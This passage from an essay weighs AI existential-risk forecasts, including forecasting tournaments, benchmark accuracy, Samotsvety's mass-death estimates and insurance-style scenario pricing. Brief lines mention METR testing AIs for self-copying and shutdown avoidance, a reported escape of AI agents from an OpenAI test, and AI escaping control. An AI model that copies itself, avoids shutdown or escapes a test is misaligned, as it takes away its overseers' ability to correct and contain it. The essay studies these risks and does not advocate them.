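In four months of discussion during the 2022 tournament, neither group changed the other's views much. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants mainly looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, because nobody would soon learn the right answer about 2100. They point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. This pattern is weak evidence of bias, because someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive around 2045 should give a low risk for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

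The 2023 study was a more intensive attempt at persuasion. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their estimates changed for reasons other than the arguments they heard.

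Misunderstanding doesn't explain the result, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups also thought powerful AI was likely. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at over 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. They differed mainly over what would happen afterwards, and how soon. The median concerned participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. When the Institute asked about the next thousand years, and about a wider set of disasters that included large falls in population or well-being, the median forecasts were much closer than those for 2100, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

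The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, which tests AI systems, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap.

The figure is so low partly because evidence moves both groups in the same direction. Suppose a concerned participant is at 20%, and would go up to 24% if METR found these abilities and down to 16% if it didn't. A sceptic at 0.1% might go up to 0.5% or down to 0.06%. If METR finds the abilities, the gap between them widens from 19.9 to 23.5 percentage points, and it narrows only if the result is reassuring. The Institute could learn a lot by asking the same 22 people for new estimates now that AI agents have escaped from a test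 at OpenAI.

One reader thought the outcome counted against the concerned group. Long arguments of this kind about the future generally turn out wrong, this reader argued, and one that fails to persuade clever people with good forecasting records probably isn't strong enough to be an exception. That is a fair reason for the concerned group to be less confident, but the sceptics also failed to convince the other side, even though they spent more than twice as long on the project.

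### What forecasters missed about AI

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check the forecasts on 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
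|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65 (the ratio of the column products). But all four depended on how quickly the same kind of AI system improved. If they amount to a single surprise, the factor is only about two to four.

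The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology, which both groups expected to progress faster than it did. For example, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect faster progress than outsiders do, and the experts were right about AI because AI happened to move fast.

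Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters didn't beat a formula that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions asked about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecast of "no change" is nearly always right about rare disasters, but it doesn't help when one is coming. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, and there was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula.

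Events since 2022 also seem to have changed few minds. Astral Codex Ten reports that the Institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, and that most of them kept their forecasts.

### Whether errors about capability matter for catastrophe

A forecaster's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe depends on when she expects very capable AI and how dangerous she thinks it will be. Benchmark results can show that she was wrong about timing, but they provide much less evidence about the danger.

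A survey after the tournament helps to separate disagreement about when AGI will arrive from disagreement about how dangerous it would be. It asked for the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. With that assumption, the median rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who answered and from 2% to 6% among the AI experts. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without the assumption and six times with it. A superforecaster who now thinks she expected AI to progress much too slowly has a reason to multiply her estimate by about four, but most of her disagreement with the experts would remain.

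Errors about capability matter more for risks in the next few years. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. The Institute found that these experts were underestimating what the models could already do, so by their own reasoning, many of them should have given estimates closer to 1.5%. Likewise, an expert in its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* who wrongly expected slow progress would typically have to raise her estimate for 2030 about twelvefold.

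Forecasters might also have been wrong about safety. One team in the 2022 tournament cited another forecasting contest, in which people had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. If that were typical, forecasters would have been too relaxed because they expected too little progress in AI capabilities and too much in safety, although one safety benchmark is very little evidence.

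The Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any of the long-term risks. With so few questions, it could easily have missed a weak link, and as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, a good score on ordinary questions can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. But for now, neither side can cite the tournament as proof that the better forecasters agree with them. More questions will close in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

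### Forecasting smaller disasters

Forecasters can estimate the chance of smaller disasters that might come before extinction, instead of looking for the right reference class for extinction itself. In October 2024, seven members of Samotsvety, the team whose record Alexander praised, considered 16 possible causes of mass death and estimated the chance that each would directly kill more than a million people in at least one of the next ten years.

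They put war at 23% in their summary table (25% in the detailed notes), a natural pandemic at 22%, AI at 10% and biological weapons at 2.2%. The categories overlap, so a war started by AI would count under both war and AI.

For pandemics they began with a base rate. They counted four large enough pandemics in the past hundred years, or 4% a year, which gives

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 33.5%

for a decade. Most then went lower, for reasons that included better treatments and lessons from COVID-19. They also noticed that pandemic deaths had passed the threshold in 12 separate years. Using 12% a year would have given 72%, but this would treat each bad year of one pandemic as a new event.

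Forecasters used several methods to estimate the risk from volcanoes. Starting from the last eruption that might kill a million people if it happened today, Tambora in 1815, they got a chance of 0.47% to 2.35% per decade. Starting from how often large eruptions occur and how much damage each might do, they got 0.09% to 0.48%. They settled on 1%. Using more than one method showed how much the estimate depended on the method chosen.

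Their estimates for AI ranged from 1% to 40%. One forecaster gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, and put the chance of a million deaths at 70% if it did and 20% if it didn't:

0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%.

The team combined six estimates into a single figure of 10% by taking the geometric mean of the odds. The arithmetic mean of the same estimates would be about 17%, so the 10% is one summary of a wide disagreement.

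The most unusual entry is a 21% chance that something not on the list would kill a million people in a year. Forecasters who add up only known dangers in effect assign zero probability to any they forgot, so even a rough figure is an improvement. One member suggested basing the estimate on how many past catastrophes would have surprised people at the time, which would be worth doing.

People will be able to check these forecasts in 2034, but one decade will be a weak test. If war, pandemics, AI and unlisted causes are independent, the team's figures imply a 43% chance that none of them kills a million people in any year of that decade.

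A war that killed a tenth of humanity would kill about 800 times as many people as one that killed a million. If disasters 800 times as deadly are 800 times as rare, as Steinhardt's rule implies, a 23% chance of the smaller war becomes a 0.03% chance of the larger one. With the heavier tail that Clauset found for battle deaths, it becomes about 0.7%. Neither curve was made for this purpose, but forecasters have no curve at all for AI, so Samotsvety's 10% doesn't imply any particular chance of a global catastrophe.

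### Scenarios and underwriters

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts can't assign probabilities to AI catastrophes nobody has imagined, and that people tend to expect only the kinds of disaster they have already seen. They propose that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how often each might happen and how much it would cost. The two groups would repeat the process regularly.

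American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. A federal programme gives them a hypothetical attack, such as a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday, and specifies the wind speed and the size of the contaminated area. Each insurer then estimates its losses. Insurers can do this even though nobody has set off such a bomb, because they can look up which of their customers have offices downwind.

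A standard insurance model shows how to combine the estimates. The total loss up to time *t* is

X(*t*) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(*t*),

where N(*t*) is the number of disasters by then and each Z is the cost of one of them. The average loss per year is the number of disasters expected in a year multiplied by their average cost. Suppose underwriters expect AI to cause a £20 billion power failure once every 50 years, which comes to £400 million a year. Then somebody thinks of a £2 trillion disaster that they would expect once in a thousand years. It adds £2 billion a year, so the original list had left out five sixths of the expected loss.

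Carpenter and colleagues also hope that the method will calm exaggerated fears, because a story that sounds frightening in outline may look implausible once someone fills in the steps. But underwriters who price forty vivid scenarios one by one could greatly overestimate the total, as the experts did with the violent endings to the Cuban missile crisis. It may help to keep the underwriters separate from the scenario writers, so that they have no stake in the stories. The underwriters could also estimate the total risk before reading any scenarios, and explain the difference if their separate figures add up to much more.

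The underwriters' figures would still be judgements. Underwriters can estimate the cost of a contaminated district fairly well from property values and past accidents, but they have no claims history for an AI that escapes control. For such cases, the method may be more useful for finding overlooked dangers than for estimating how likely they are.
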